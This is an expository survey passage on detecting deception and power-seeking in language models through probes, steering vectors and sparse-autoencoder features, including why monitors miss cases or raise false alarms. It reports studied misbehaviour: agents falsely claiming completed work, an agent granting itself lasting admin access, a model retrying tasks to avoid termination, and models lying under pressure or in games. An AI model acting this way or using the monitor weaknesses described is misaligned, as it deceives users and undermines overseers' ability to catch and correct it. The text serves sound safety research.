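She and her colleagues argue that a concept must be both present and linearly separable to be steered. The activations lined up more closely with the emotion vectors as training went on, which fits this explanation. Steering for correct answers to multiple-choice questions progressed similarly, lowering accuracy early in training and raising it later.

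The method could partly explain the timing. Each vector was the direction in which the differences between paired examples varied most, and early in training that direction may have captured something other than the emotion. The researchers also used the same steering strength for every version of the model. If the typical size of activations changed during training, the same strength would have changed the activations proportionally more in some versions than in others. Finding the best strength for each version would show whether anger became steerable so suddenly.

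### Why equal strengths are not equal pushes

The effect of a given strength depends on the vector's length and on what the model does with it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed this in a simplified model where each concept is a set of tokens and the output layer acts directly on the steered activation. Let p(z) be the ordinary probability of token z, and let M(z) measure how much likelier z is in texts about the concept than in other texts, on a logarithmic scale. The steered probability is then proportional to

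p(z) · exp(αM(z))

Suppose a model is choosing between "the", "angry" and "furious", with M values of 0, 1 and 2:

| Strength α | "the" | "angry" | "furious" | Both anger words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 43% | 31% | 26% | 57% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 97% |

As the steering strength α increases, "angry" becomes more likely and then less likely, while the combined probability of "angry" and "furious" rises along an S-shaped curve. At high strengths the model writes "furious" almost every time, so the concept score is near its maximum just as the text becomes repetitive. Doubling every M value would have the same effect as doubling α, so a strength that is moderate for one concept can be excessive for another. The best strength also depends on the starting probabilities, so it changes from one prompt to the next.

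The theory also describes the damage to the model's predictions. For small strengths, the average prediction error grows by about

½ V α²

where V is the variance of M over the tokens that the model would normally write. Doubling the strength therefore does about four times as much damage, and the amount differs between concepts because V does. At very high strengths the damage levels off, because the model's output no longer depends on the prompt.

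Tests on eleven language models showed the predicted rise and fall for individual words and the predicted growth in error. The S-shaped curve was less regular, because some vectors made the models produce punctuation instead of words about the concept. The theory assumes that every concept is a separate set of tokens, so it has the same difficulty as the logit lens with the concept of honesty.

Steering vectors of the same length, applied at the same strength, can change a model's output scores by different amounts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) found this in Steerling-8B, a model they trained to use a labelled direction for each of its known concepts, even after scaling every direction to length 1. They therefore set each concept's strength so that its largest direct effect on any token's score was the same. For example, if one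 direction raises its most affected token's score by 0.5 per unit of strength and another by 2, a target increase of 10 requires strengths of 20 and 5.

This calibration equalises the effect on one word, but effects on the rest of the text may still differ. Sadeghi and Becker match vectors by how much they change predictions on neutral sentences, which accounts for more of the side effects but requires running the steered model at several strengths. They point out that two vectors that disturb neutral text equally may still disturb a particular task by different amounts.

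## Why deception is hard to detect with one probe

Like honesty, deception has no single word that expresses it. It also covers many different acts, which makes it a hard case for any method that looks for one direction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that researchers often propose detecting deception from a model's internal states because a capable deceiver could behave just like an honest model.

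### What counts as deception

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to import ten files and only eight go through. The agent's reply could depart from that fact in several ways:

| Kind | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| False statement | Writes that it imported all ten files |
| Concealment | Describes the eight files in detail and never mentions the other two |
| Evasion | Changes the subject when the user asks about missing files |
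| Role-play | Writes that all ten files are in, because the user asked it to play a careless clerk |

None of these replies proves an intention to mislead. A false statement may be a mistake, so researchers usually call it a lie only if the model believes it is false. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie.

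Intention is harder to establish. Smith and colleagues reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. If developers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, its wrong answers are probably a learned response to the name, not an attempt to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the model adapts its answers to what the listener seems to believe.

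Concealment and evasion don't require a false statement. *AgentDecept* (2026) counts an omission as concealment only if the agent knew about the missing files, the files matter, and leaving them out gives the user a false picture. Researchers have also tested these kinds of deception less. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them tested fabrication, but only 18% tested omission and three touched on statements that are true but misleading.

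Researchers disagree about whether role-play counts as deception. One benchmark tells the model that it is a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in character and described its posture and expression, so Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed in the situation or meant to fool anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) assigns the deceptive aim to the person who tells a model to deceive, unless the model itself chooses the misleading behaviour for its effect.

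*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts role-played falsehoods as lies because the user reads the same false content either way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts it as an error when a probe flags harmless role-play. A probe that flags a role-played falsehood can therefore be scored as correct in one study and wrong in the other.

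### The instruction-pair probe

Much of this research builds on a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They told a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then wrote the model's reply themselves, using the same statement for both instructions, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal".

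The researchers recorded the activations for every token of the reply except the last five. For a short statement, the probe's input is something like "The blue whale is the", without the words that make the statement true or false. They trained the probe, a linear classifier, to distinguish which instruction came before the reply. Because the replies are identical, the probe can only use what the instruction changes in the activations, which the researchers hoped would be an intention to deceive.

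In early tests, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of deception absent from its training data, including a model hiding insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on a test.

In later tests, Natarajan and colleagues found that such probes also flag fiction and role-play that deceive nobody. They also cite a 2024 analysis by J. Levy, in which similar classifiers seemed to distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

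The training labels may be part of the problem, because they record which instruction the model received and not whether it lied. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how often the two agree. Suppose both instructions are equally common, and the model lies in a share d₀ of its replies under the honest one and d₁ under the deceptive one. The labels then match lying in a share

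½[(1 − d₀) + d₁]

of cases. If the model never lies under the honest instruction and lies 60% of the time under the deceptive one, the labels are right 80% of the time. In the original training data, the same statement follows both instructions, so d₀ and d₁ are equal and the labels match only 50% of the time.

Jayabahu also inserted replies that gave no answer. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received, so a high score on that task doesn't show that a probe detects lies.

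### Changing the instruction

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether other instructions would produce better probes. They used Claude to write pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. For evasion, one instruction is to answer directly and the other is to deflect without lying outright. They added seven control pairs for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, and 34 pairs that reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

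They then trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction, training facts, tokens and layer. They scored each probe on small samples from three test sets and measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The wording of the instruction explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the training facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

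These shares depend on which options the researchers compared. They tried dozens of instructions but only three layers of Gemma, so the result doesn't show that the choice of layer matters little in general. Al Zami and colleagues report that an instruction-pair probe at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 on one set of lies. A probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer ranked those lies well.

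In the main comparison, Natarajan and colleagues used ten test sets of Gemma's own replies:

| How the researchers chose the probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original instruction pair for every set | 0.689 |
| The best single probe for every set | 0.721 |
| The best of the deception-specific probes for each set, picked afterwards | 0.797 |

Looking for a better general probe gained only 0.032, while picking a probe for each set gained 0.108. The averages also hide large differences between sets:

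| What the model does in the test set | Original probe | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to convince a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubles down on a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately does badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The original probe is almost perfect on one dataset and worse than guessing on another. Instructions about concealment worked best for detecting deliberately poor test performance, while the best pair for detecting lies under pressure contrasted telling an inconvenient truth with giving a convenient answer.

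In one example of a model under pressure, the prompt told it to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. A customer then asked whether Boeing had known about a software problem before two of its aircraft crashed. The model answered truthfully. The original probe still flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

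### Why picking probes afterwards gives an upper bound

The researchers got the average of 0.797 by using each test set's labels to pick the probe for that set. Someone monitoring a model doesn't have those labels. No other rule for picking one of the same probes per set could have scored higher on this data.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several probes also inflates the measured score by chance. Suppose 16 probes each have a true AUROC of 0.70, and random error moves each measured score up or down by about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 0.79 on average, even though that probe is no better than the others. Probes tested on the same replies tend to share their errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

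Part of the gain from picking the best probe for each test set is real. Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of each test set and checked how it ranked on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. The choice of probe was very stable for a test set in which the model was instructed to deceive, but unstable for one in which it doubled down on a lie.

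They also created a new test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception, to see whether a researcher who knows the kind in advance can pick the right probe. The matching probe beat the original one on 12 of the 16 sets and was among the three best on eight, compared with the three expected by chance. But the researchers produced the replies in these sets by telling the model to use or avoid each kind of deception, which resembles how they trained the probes, so spontaneous deception would be a harder test.

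### Readable one kind at a time

Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on 80% of each test set and tested them on the remaining 20%. On nine of the ten sets, these probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993. A linear probe can therefore detect each kind of deception in those sets almost perfectly, but none of the directions from the instruction pairs works well on all of them. The 0.797 limit applies only to choosing among those directions.

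High scores within one set call for some caution because a probe trained and tested on the same kind of reply can use anything that separates the two groups, including topic or phrasing. The smallest set also had only 54 replies, which left about 11 for testing.

The 16 kinds of deception seem to need fewer than 16 directions. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave similar scores to the same replies, with correlations of about 0.85. The probe for counterfeit evidence behaved differently from all the others.

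Whether anyone told the model to deceive may matter as much as how it deceives. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B's replies when it was instructed to deceive with its replies when it only had an incentive to. The directions for instructed and incentivized deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, so they were about 60 degrees apart.

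Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98.0% accurate on instructed deception, while those trained on instructed deception were 89.3% accurate on spontaneous deception. The gap was much wider for classifiers that also identified the type of deception. When trained on spontaneous examples, they identified all instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions, but when trained on instructed examples, they identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. These results come from one model, and another language model labelled the spontaneous replies, but they are a reason to doubt detectors trained only on instructed deception.

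### When truth and the expected answer coincide

It is tempting to read a score below 0.5 as a sign that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu shows that the training examples can produce such a score by themselves. The argument is about probes that read what is true, and it uses a game in which the model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. There are four possible examples:

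| Listener | True bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the two ally examples and labels them 0 and 1 according to the true bit. Labelling them with the expected answer would give the same labels, so training would produce the same probe. The labels therefore can't show whether the probe detects the true bit or the expected answer.

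The rival examples can distinguish the two probes. A probe that reads the true bit scores the third example low and the fourth high, for an AUROC of 1. A probe that reads the expected answer does the reverse, and its AUROC of 0 makes it look as if the model no longer represents the truth. Jayabahu calls this coincidence of labels perfect aliasing.

Training on all four examples with the true bit as the label removes the ambiguity, because the expected answer does not match the label in either rival example. Reversing the ally-trained probe's scores is not a substitute, because it would put the ally examples in the wrong order.

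Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals and did so in every test. The prompt assigned new letters to 0 and 1 each time so that the answer was not tied to any particular output token. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally examples scored 0.006 on rival examples, but probes trained on both scored 1.000, which shows that the model still represented the truth linearly.

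The comparison is slightly uneven because the probes trained on both kinds of listener had about twice as many examples. They also needed labelled cases of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. Since the prompt states the secret bit, the probe could be detecting a leftover copy of it. In another version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. Probes were no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying.

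Aliasing can reverse a probe's score, but it does not always do so. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969. The argument also does not establish why the instruction-pair probe scored 0.374 on lies under pressure, since that probe was trained on instructions, not truth labels.

### Compliance and wording as false cues

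Von Klinski and colleagues tested existing probes for a similar confusion. A model trained to be honest usually disobeys that training when it lies, so a probe may learn to detect disobedience instead of falsehood. To separate the two, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is true but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is false but follows it. On examples like these, the instruction-pair probe scored only 0.170.

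A role-play test showed the same weakness. The researchers collected false answers from the model playing 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and true answers from the model as an ordinary assistant. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.862 when each answer followed its own prompt, but only 0.438 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Much of its apparent success therefore came from the difference between prompts.

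The researchers then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, together with questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so that obedience and truth conflict. The new probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test, which its training data prepared it for, and 0.976 on true and false answers after the same character's prompt. The second result is stronger evidence because the training data contained none of those characters. Other false cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, a different probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for known cues but still scored 0.171 on the role-play.

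The wording of a reply can also mislead a detector. Al Zami and colleagues studied lies in which Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. To remove that cue, they compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

On these identical replies, directions built from honest and deceptive role-play did no better than random directions could at Llama's middle layer. The researchers therefore built another direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, inserting the same denial after both. It separated lies from honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third. This direction depends on whether the model can answer the question, so it suits lies about knowledge but would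 be poorly suited to detecting flattery.

### Finding a more general direction

A probe trained on one kind of lie can fail on another even if the model has a direction shared by both, because training on one kind may find a narrower direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using statements that were true or false by definition, by experience, by logic, within a work of fiction or in ethics.

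Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. When the researchers trained one linear probe on all the kinds, including sycophantic lies, it did well on every kind. This shows that a shared direction exists for these sets. Because the probe had seen labelled examples of each kind, the result doesn't show that it would catch a kind of lie missing from its training data.

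Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, try to detect new kinds of deception by limiting what a probe can use. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them in other settings. They took the 100 principal components of the training activations (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most) and trained probes on only some of them, so that the probes would have fewer accidental cues to learn.

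| How the researchers chose components | Reports about insider trading | Deliberately bad test results |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (full activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with labelled examples from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the bottom row, the researchers added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on labelled examples from the new setting. About 15 components were enough. The probe still learned only from the role-play data, but its scores are an upper bound because the researchers chose the components using labels that a monitor wouldn't have.

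The method in the middle row needs no such labels. A language model described how the training examples at the two ends of each component differed, then rated how well that difference would carry over to other settings. Keeping the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound for insider trading but only 25% for bad test results. Keeping the components that the ordinary probe relied on most did not produce a similar gain, which is consistent with the probe having learned the surface features of the role-play. This evidence comes from one model and one training set.

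Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, instead enlarged the training data. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and labelled each by whether the model stated something it had good reason to believe was false. Their strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks for AI agents, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' visible text and actions. In a separate test where lies and honest denials looked the same, a probe reached 0.995.

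These probes detect known falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't try to detect an intention to mislead or statements that are true but misleading, so much of concealment and evasion remains untested. The probes are also applied after a follow-up question, such as whether the model answered truthfully. They compare the model's activations when "Yes" is inserted as its reply with its activations when "No" is inserted.

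The strongest designs also use more than a single direction. One of them is a small neural network that combines activations from many tokens and six layers. For comparison, the researchers averaged ordinary linear probes from several layers. On most of the larger models, the four designs they tried scored within 0.05 of one another on one of the agent benchmarks. On Kimi K3, a large open model, the averaged linear probes scored 0.89, while the two designs that combine many tokens and layers scored 0.98. Linear probes can therefore come close to the strongest designs when the training data is broad enough, though not on every model.

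Scores were still rising with more training data when the researchers reached the full set. Every smaller sample drew equally on all 28 sources, so the result shows that more examples help, but not whether more kinds of examples do. Comparing training on a few sources with training on all 28, using the same number of transcripts, would show how much the variety contributes.

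## Monitoring for power-seeking and other broad safety concepts

Power-seeking can be harder to detect than lying because it often involves no false statement that someone could check against the facts. An AI agent that gives itself lasting access to a server may describe its work accurately and never use the word "power". Such acts are also rare, so a monitor has to examine many harmless actions for each one it should flag. How reliably the monitor catches them depends on which acts its designers had in mind and how many false alarms they can tolerate.

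### What "power" covers

The word "power" can refer to a power station's output, an exponent, or the political control a party loses in an election, none of which involves a model seeking power. Even in its political sense, the word mostly appears in text about power, such as a history of a coup.

Researchers who measure power-seeking also mean different things by it. *Cortex* (2026) uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 4 on how much they express a desire for power or acknowledge its value, so the model being tested can get a high score without taking any action.

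*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) looks for power-seeking in models' actions instead, by putting them in charge of a simulated Linux server. It defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. For example, an agent asked to secure remote logins counts as seeking power if it also adds its own key so that it can always log in as administrator.

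If the user had asked for that key, adding it would be part of the task. A monitor therefore has to compare the action with the task, because it can't judge the command alone.

Power-seeking doesn't have to be deceptive either. In some runs, Azarm and colleagues told the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to tasks it had failed and openly said it was doing so to raise its score. The researchers count this as self-preservation, one of their five kinds of power-seeking, but even a perfect lie detector would have missed it because the model wasn't lying.

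### What three detectors would pick up

A researcher could look for power-seeking with an SAE feature for the word "power", a vector for power-seeking as a personality trait, or a probe trained on examples of power-seeking actions. The table shows what each should detect, based on how it works rather than on test results.

| Example | Word feature | Trait vector | Probe trained on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
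| "The station's power output fell" | Active | Low | Low |
| A history of a military coup | Active where the word appears | Possibly high | Low, if the training data included such texts as negatives |
| A model writes that it would like more influence | Inactive unless it writes "power" | High | Uncertain |
| An agent gives itself access that its task doesn't require | Inactive | Uncertain | High, if the case resembles the training examples |
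| An agent creates the same access because the user asked for it | Inactive | Uncertain | Low, if the training data included authorised cases |

The word feature is the easiest to find and the least useful. The trait vector suits the kind of power-seeking scored in *Cortex*, while the probe suits the kind in *SysAdmin*. The probe needs the most preparation because someone has to collect examples of unauthorised actions and similar authorised ones.

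### Safety-labelled features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues list seven SAE features under "power-seeking behavior". Three have descriptions close to that label: expressions of desire to seize power, world domination, and villainous plots to take over the world. The others cover political revolution, betrayal, surprise attacks, and mentions of harm such as credit card theft. A related feature, for biding one's time, activates on dialogue about waiting for revenge. All of these descriptions concern what people write rather than what an AI agent does.

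Steering some of the safety features changed Claude's behaviour. When the researchers held a feature for secrecy at five times its highest recorded value, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user.

Templeton and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from such results. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different, they write, and their work doesn't show that any of these features is useful for safety. They consider it more important to learn when the features activate. When they asked Claude simple questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", one of the most active features was for artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They note that this doesn't imply malicious goals, since Claude might use such a feature to explain that it is trained to be harmless. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever this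 feature was active would therefore raise false alarms on ordinary conversations.

A feature for security vulnerabilities activated both on discussions of them and on code that contained them. This is some reason for optimism, because it shows that one feature can respond to both talk about a thing and the thing itself. Nobody has shown that the power-seeking features also activate on commands an agent issues to gain power. The SAEs' training text also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users.

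DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested features labelled as deception on actual lies. They gave models the record of a party game in which the model secretly leads a faction that will lose if it tells the truth, and another player demands to know its side. All 38 models lied at least once. In Gemma 2, most of the features labelled as deception stayed inactive during the lies, and only one feature, for secrecy, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down did not stop the model from lying, although the same method stopped it from mentioning bananas.

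A monitor built on the features labelled as deception would have missed most of these lies. The labels may be wrong, the lies may depend on many features at once, or a general deception feature may miss common cases through absorption. DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and they ran few trials per model.

### Trait vectors as monitors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as sycophancy. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) describe the method as a difference of means between the model's answers to the same questions when told to show a trait and when told to avoid it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring among the uses of these vectors.

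*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this works for "evil" in models fine-tuned to be evil, either always or only after a trigger. Activations moved sharply along the vector when the trigger appeared, and the further they moved, the more evil the behaviour was. Prompts that got harmful answers by appealing to the evil persona also moved activations far along the vector, while direct malicious requests that failed left them near the baseline. But the activations came from the model's responses, and the comparison was between harmful responses and failed attacks, so the vector may have detected harmful text that a monitor reading the output would also have caught.

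An earlier warning would be more useful. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) uses trait vectors to score the last token of a chatbot's setup instructions, before the chatbot has written anything. Users' expectations of their own chatbots disagreed with these scores on 11 of 15 traits. This doesn't show that the users were wrong, because the study used the scores as the reference.

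A model trained to be safe may also refuse to produce the examples needed to build a vector for a harmful trait. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues couldn't build a vector for "evil" from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and had to take one from a fine-tuned version. Their list of 53 traits includes "autonomous" and "opportunistic" but not power-seeking. Both models they tested showed those two traits strongly without steering, so a monitor for autonomy might raise alarms during much of an agent's ordinary work.

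A vector's meaning can also depend on the character the model is playing. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes research on a direction for how much a model likes a task. The direction was weakly active for writing a phishing email when the model was its usual assistant, but strongly active when it played an evil persona. That could help a monitor notice the change of persona. But the paper also reports that a direction for whether a claim is true shifts with the persona, so a truth probe may show what the current character treats as true.

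### The shortage of direct tests

Very few published studies appear to test a probe or SAE on power-seeking that the model wasn't told to show. One likely reason is a lack of examples. Azarm and colleagues ran seven models through 2,800 tasks. A language model judge flagged 51 of them, and human reviewers confirmed 40. Forty examples are very few for training and testing a probe, especially when they are split across five kinds of power-seeking.

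Even some of the flagged cases were ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished its task and started the next one in the queue without being asked, guessing the instructions from the task's name. The researchers attribute some of this to hallucination rather than a drive for control. They tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where that was standard practice. A probe trained on the judge's labels would learn to treat both kinds of case as the judge did.

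Researchers can get more examples by telling a model to seek power. When Azarm and colleagues did this, the judge flagged all 40 runs. But instructed cases may be a poor substitute for spontaneous ones, since probes trained on instructed deception transferred imperfectly to spontaneous deception. Smith and colleagues consider the lack of clear, labelled examples the main bottleneck for deception detectors, and the shortage looks worse for power-seeking.

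### Why steering a trait doesn't show that a monitor will detect it

Bas and Novak's steering vector made Llama 3.1 8B express much more power-seeking, but it might not make a good monitor, because a model can produce the same behaviour in more than one way.

A vector that steers a model towards a behaviour can fail to detect that behaviour. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and later layers make the agent take extra access whenever their sum is above 1. Adding the vector (2, 0) to an ordinary activation of (0, 0) produces the behaviour, so steering works. But if the behaviour naturally occurs at (0, 2), a detector that takes the dot product of each activation with the same vector scores it 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0, the same as the ordinary activation, and so misses every natural case.

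Steering may also need activations that never occur naturally. Templeton and colleagues typically had to set features outside the range they had observed in text to get interesting effects. Such experiments show how the model behaves at extreme values, but a monitor has to detect the concept at normal ones.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that averaging activations over each reply worked well for steering sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B but less well for detecting it. On maths questions unlike the training data, steering with a difference of means computed from these averages raised the judged sycophancy of the replies from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10. On the same questions, the two probes that averaged over the reply were the worst of five at detecting sycophancy. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly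 in their last words, so averaging diluted the signal.

The comparison isn't exact, since the steering used layers 6 to 10 and the detectors used layer 19. The steered replies were also fairly incoherent. Still, a researcher who saw only the steering result would have picked one of the weaker detectors.

### How many alarms are correct

*AgentDecept* shows that a probe with an excellent AUROC can still be hard to use. The study gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps, with pressures such as a conflicting order from a manager or a corrupted file. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of queries before deleting any emails but reported that it had deleted them all. A language model produced the labels for the probes by comparing each agent's reports with the record of its actions.

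The researchers couldn't read the activations of the closed models they tested, so they ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on its activations. The probes are therefore, in effect, text monitors that take little compute, and they measure what GLM represents as it processes the transcript rather than what the acting model intended.

On transcripts from Gemini models, the probe for falsification (explicit false claims) reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 2% false-alarm rate, it caught 56.8% of the 37 cases. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%, or seven cases. AUROC summarises the ranking at every threshold, including many that would produce far too many alarms, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good results at a strict threshold.

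How many alarms are correct also depends on how common the behaviour is. If a share π of cases are bad, and the monitor catches a share t of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of alarms that are correct is

πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

Suppose one case in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are bad and 99,900 are harmless:

| False-alarm rate | Bad cases caught | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
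|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

At the 2% setting, fewer than 3% of alarms are correct. The share is even lower at the stricter 1% setting, which halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the correct ones. In the test set, where about one transcript in nine contained falsification, about 78% of alarms would be correct at the 2% setting. A monitor can therefore look reliable on a benchmark but produce mostly false alarms in deployment.

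If one case in 1,000 is bad, a probe that catches 56.8% of bad cases would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.06% for half its alarms to be correct. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of harmless examples, but this test had only 295 harmless transcripts.

These calculations treat a turn and a transcript as the same unit, but *AgentDecept* counts catches per transcript and false alarms per turn. Agents took 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 2% of turns, about 28% of harmless 16-turn transcripts would contain at least one. Only about one flagged transcript in 500 would be a real case. False alarms probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would make real cases a larger share of flagged transcripts.

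### Narrower targets and stated threats

A common proposal is to replace one broad monitor with several narrow ones. For power-seeking, the five kinds in *SysAdmin* are a natural starting point: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment, and concealment. The best evidence for this approach comes from research on deception, where probes matched to a particular kind of deception often did better than a general probe.

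Using several monitors together can produce more false alarms. Five monitors that each wrongly flag 2% of cases would together wrongly flag up to 10%. To keep the total at 2%, each would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, and the *AgentDecept* probe caught less than a fifth of cases even at a rate of 1%. That study also combined its falsification probe with probes for concealment and equivocation. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the combination caught 35.9% of all deceptive transcripts, while the falsification probe alone caught 56.8% of falsification cases. The wider test added only two deceptive transcripts, so most of the drop must come from falsification cases that the combination missed.

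Monitoring only the kinds of power-seeking that matter in a given deployment makes sense. A company whose agent manages servers might define the threat as "the agent gives itself access that outlasts its task" and build a probe to detect it. The company can draw examples from realistic server logs, using authorised changes as negative examples. Such a probe doesn't protect against threats the company didn't think of.

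A probe may also fail on a threat that looks different from its training data. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for deception on instruction pairs, and nearly all of them scored above 0.95 on a new test that, like the training data, paired identical replies with different prompts. The best probe scored only 0.706 on role-play where the replies differed. A threat statement should therefore describe the format of the data as well as the act.

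### SAEs for unknown concepts, probes for known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the choice of tool should depend on whether the researcher can name the concept in advance. When the concept is known, simpler methods usually work better. The paper cites a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. This is unsurprising because an SAE's features are computed from the activations and can't contain more information than they do.

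When researchers don't know which concept to look for, an SAE can give them a list of candidates, which a probe can't. Researchers used one to find which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers click. Others found that a feature for "rabbit" was active in Claude before it wrote a line of verse ending in that word, which suggested that Claude planned its rhymes. An unreliable feature is less of a problem in this kind of search, because researchers can check the idea it suggests against the data without using the feature again.

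Templeton and colleagues had a similar experience with deception. They asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude falsely claimed to have done so. They noticed a feature for internal conflict among those active just before the reply. Turning it up made Claude admit that it couldn't forget the word. The researchers say they might not have predicted that feature.

For power-seeking, a team could compare transcripts in which an agent took access it didn't need with similar ones in which it didn't, look for features that differ, check them, and train a probe on those that pass. The check is needed because features may differ for reasons unrelated to power-seeking. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that SAE features separated responses that went along with insider trading from refusals. But the features that differed most were for topics such as securities regulation and quantities in structured data,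 which could reflect the content of a trade rather than a decision to break the rules.

An SAE also can't reveal a concept it has no feature for, and it is most likely to lack features for rare concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge another objection, that the most important problems may involve known concepts. This applies to much of safety monitoring, since developers can already name deception and power-seeking. There, SAEs are mainly useful for finding forms of these behaviors that nobody has listed.

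### Combining internal and text monitors

A probe takes so little computation that it can run on every token. Bajwa and Poesio cite a probe for high-stakes conversations that performed about as well as fine-tuned language models while using up to a million times less computation. A probe could therefore screen everything and pass what it flags to a slower monitor that reads the text.

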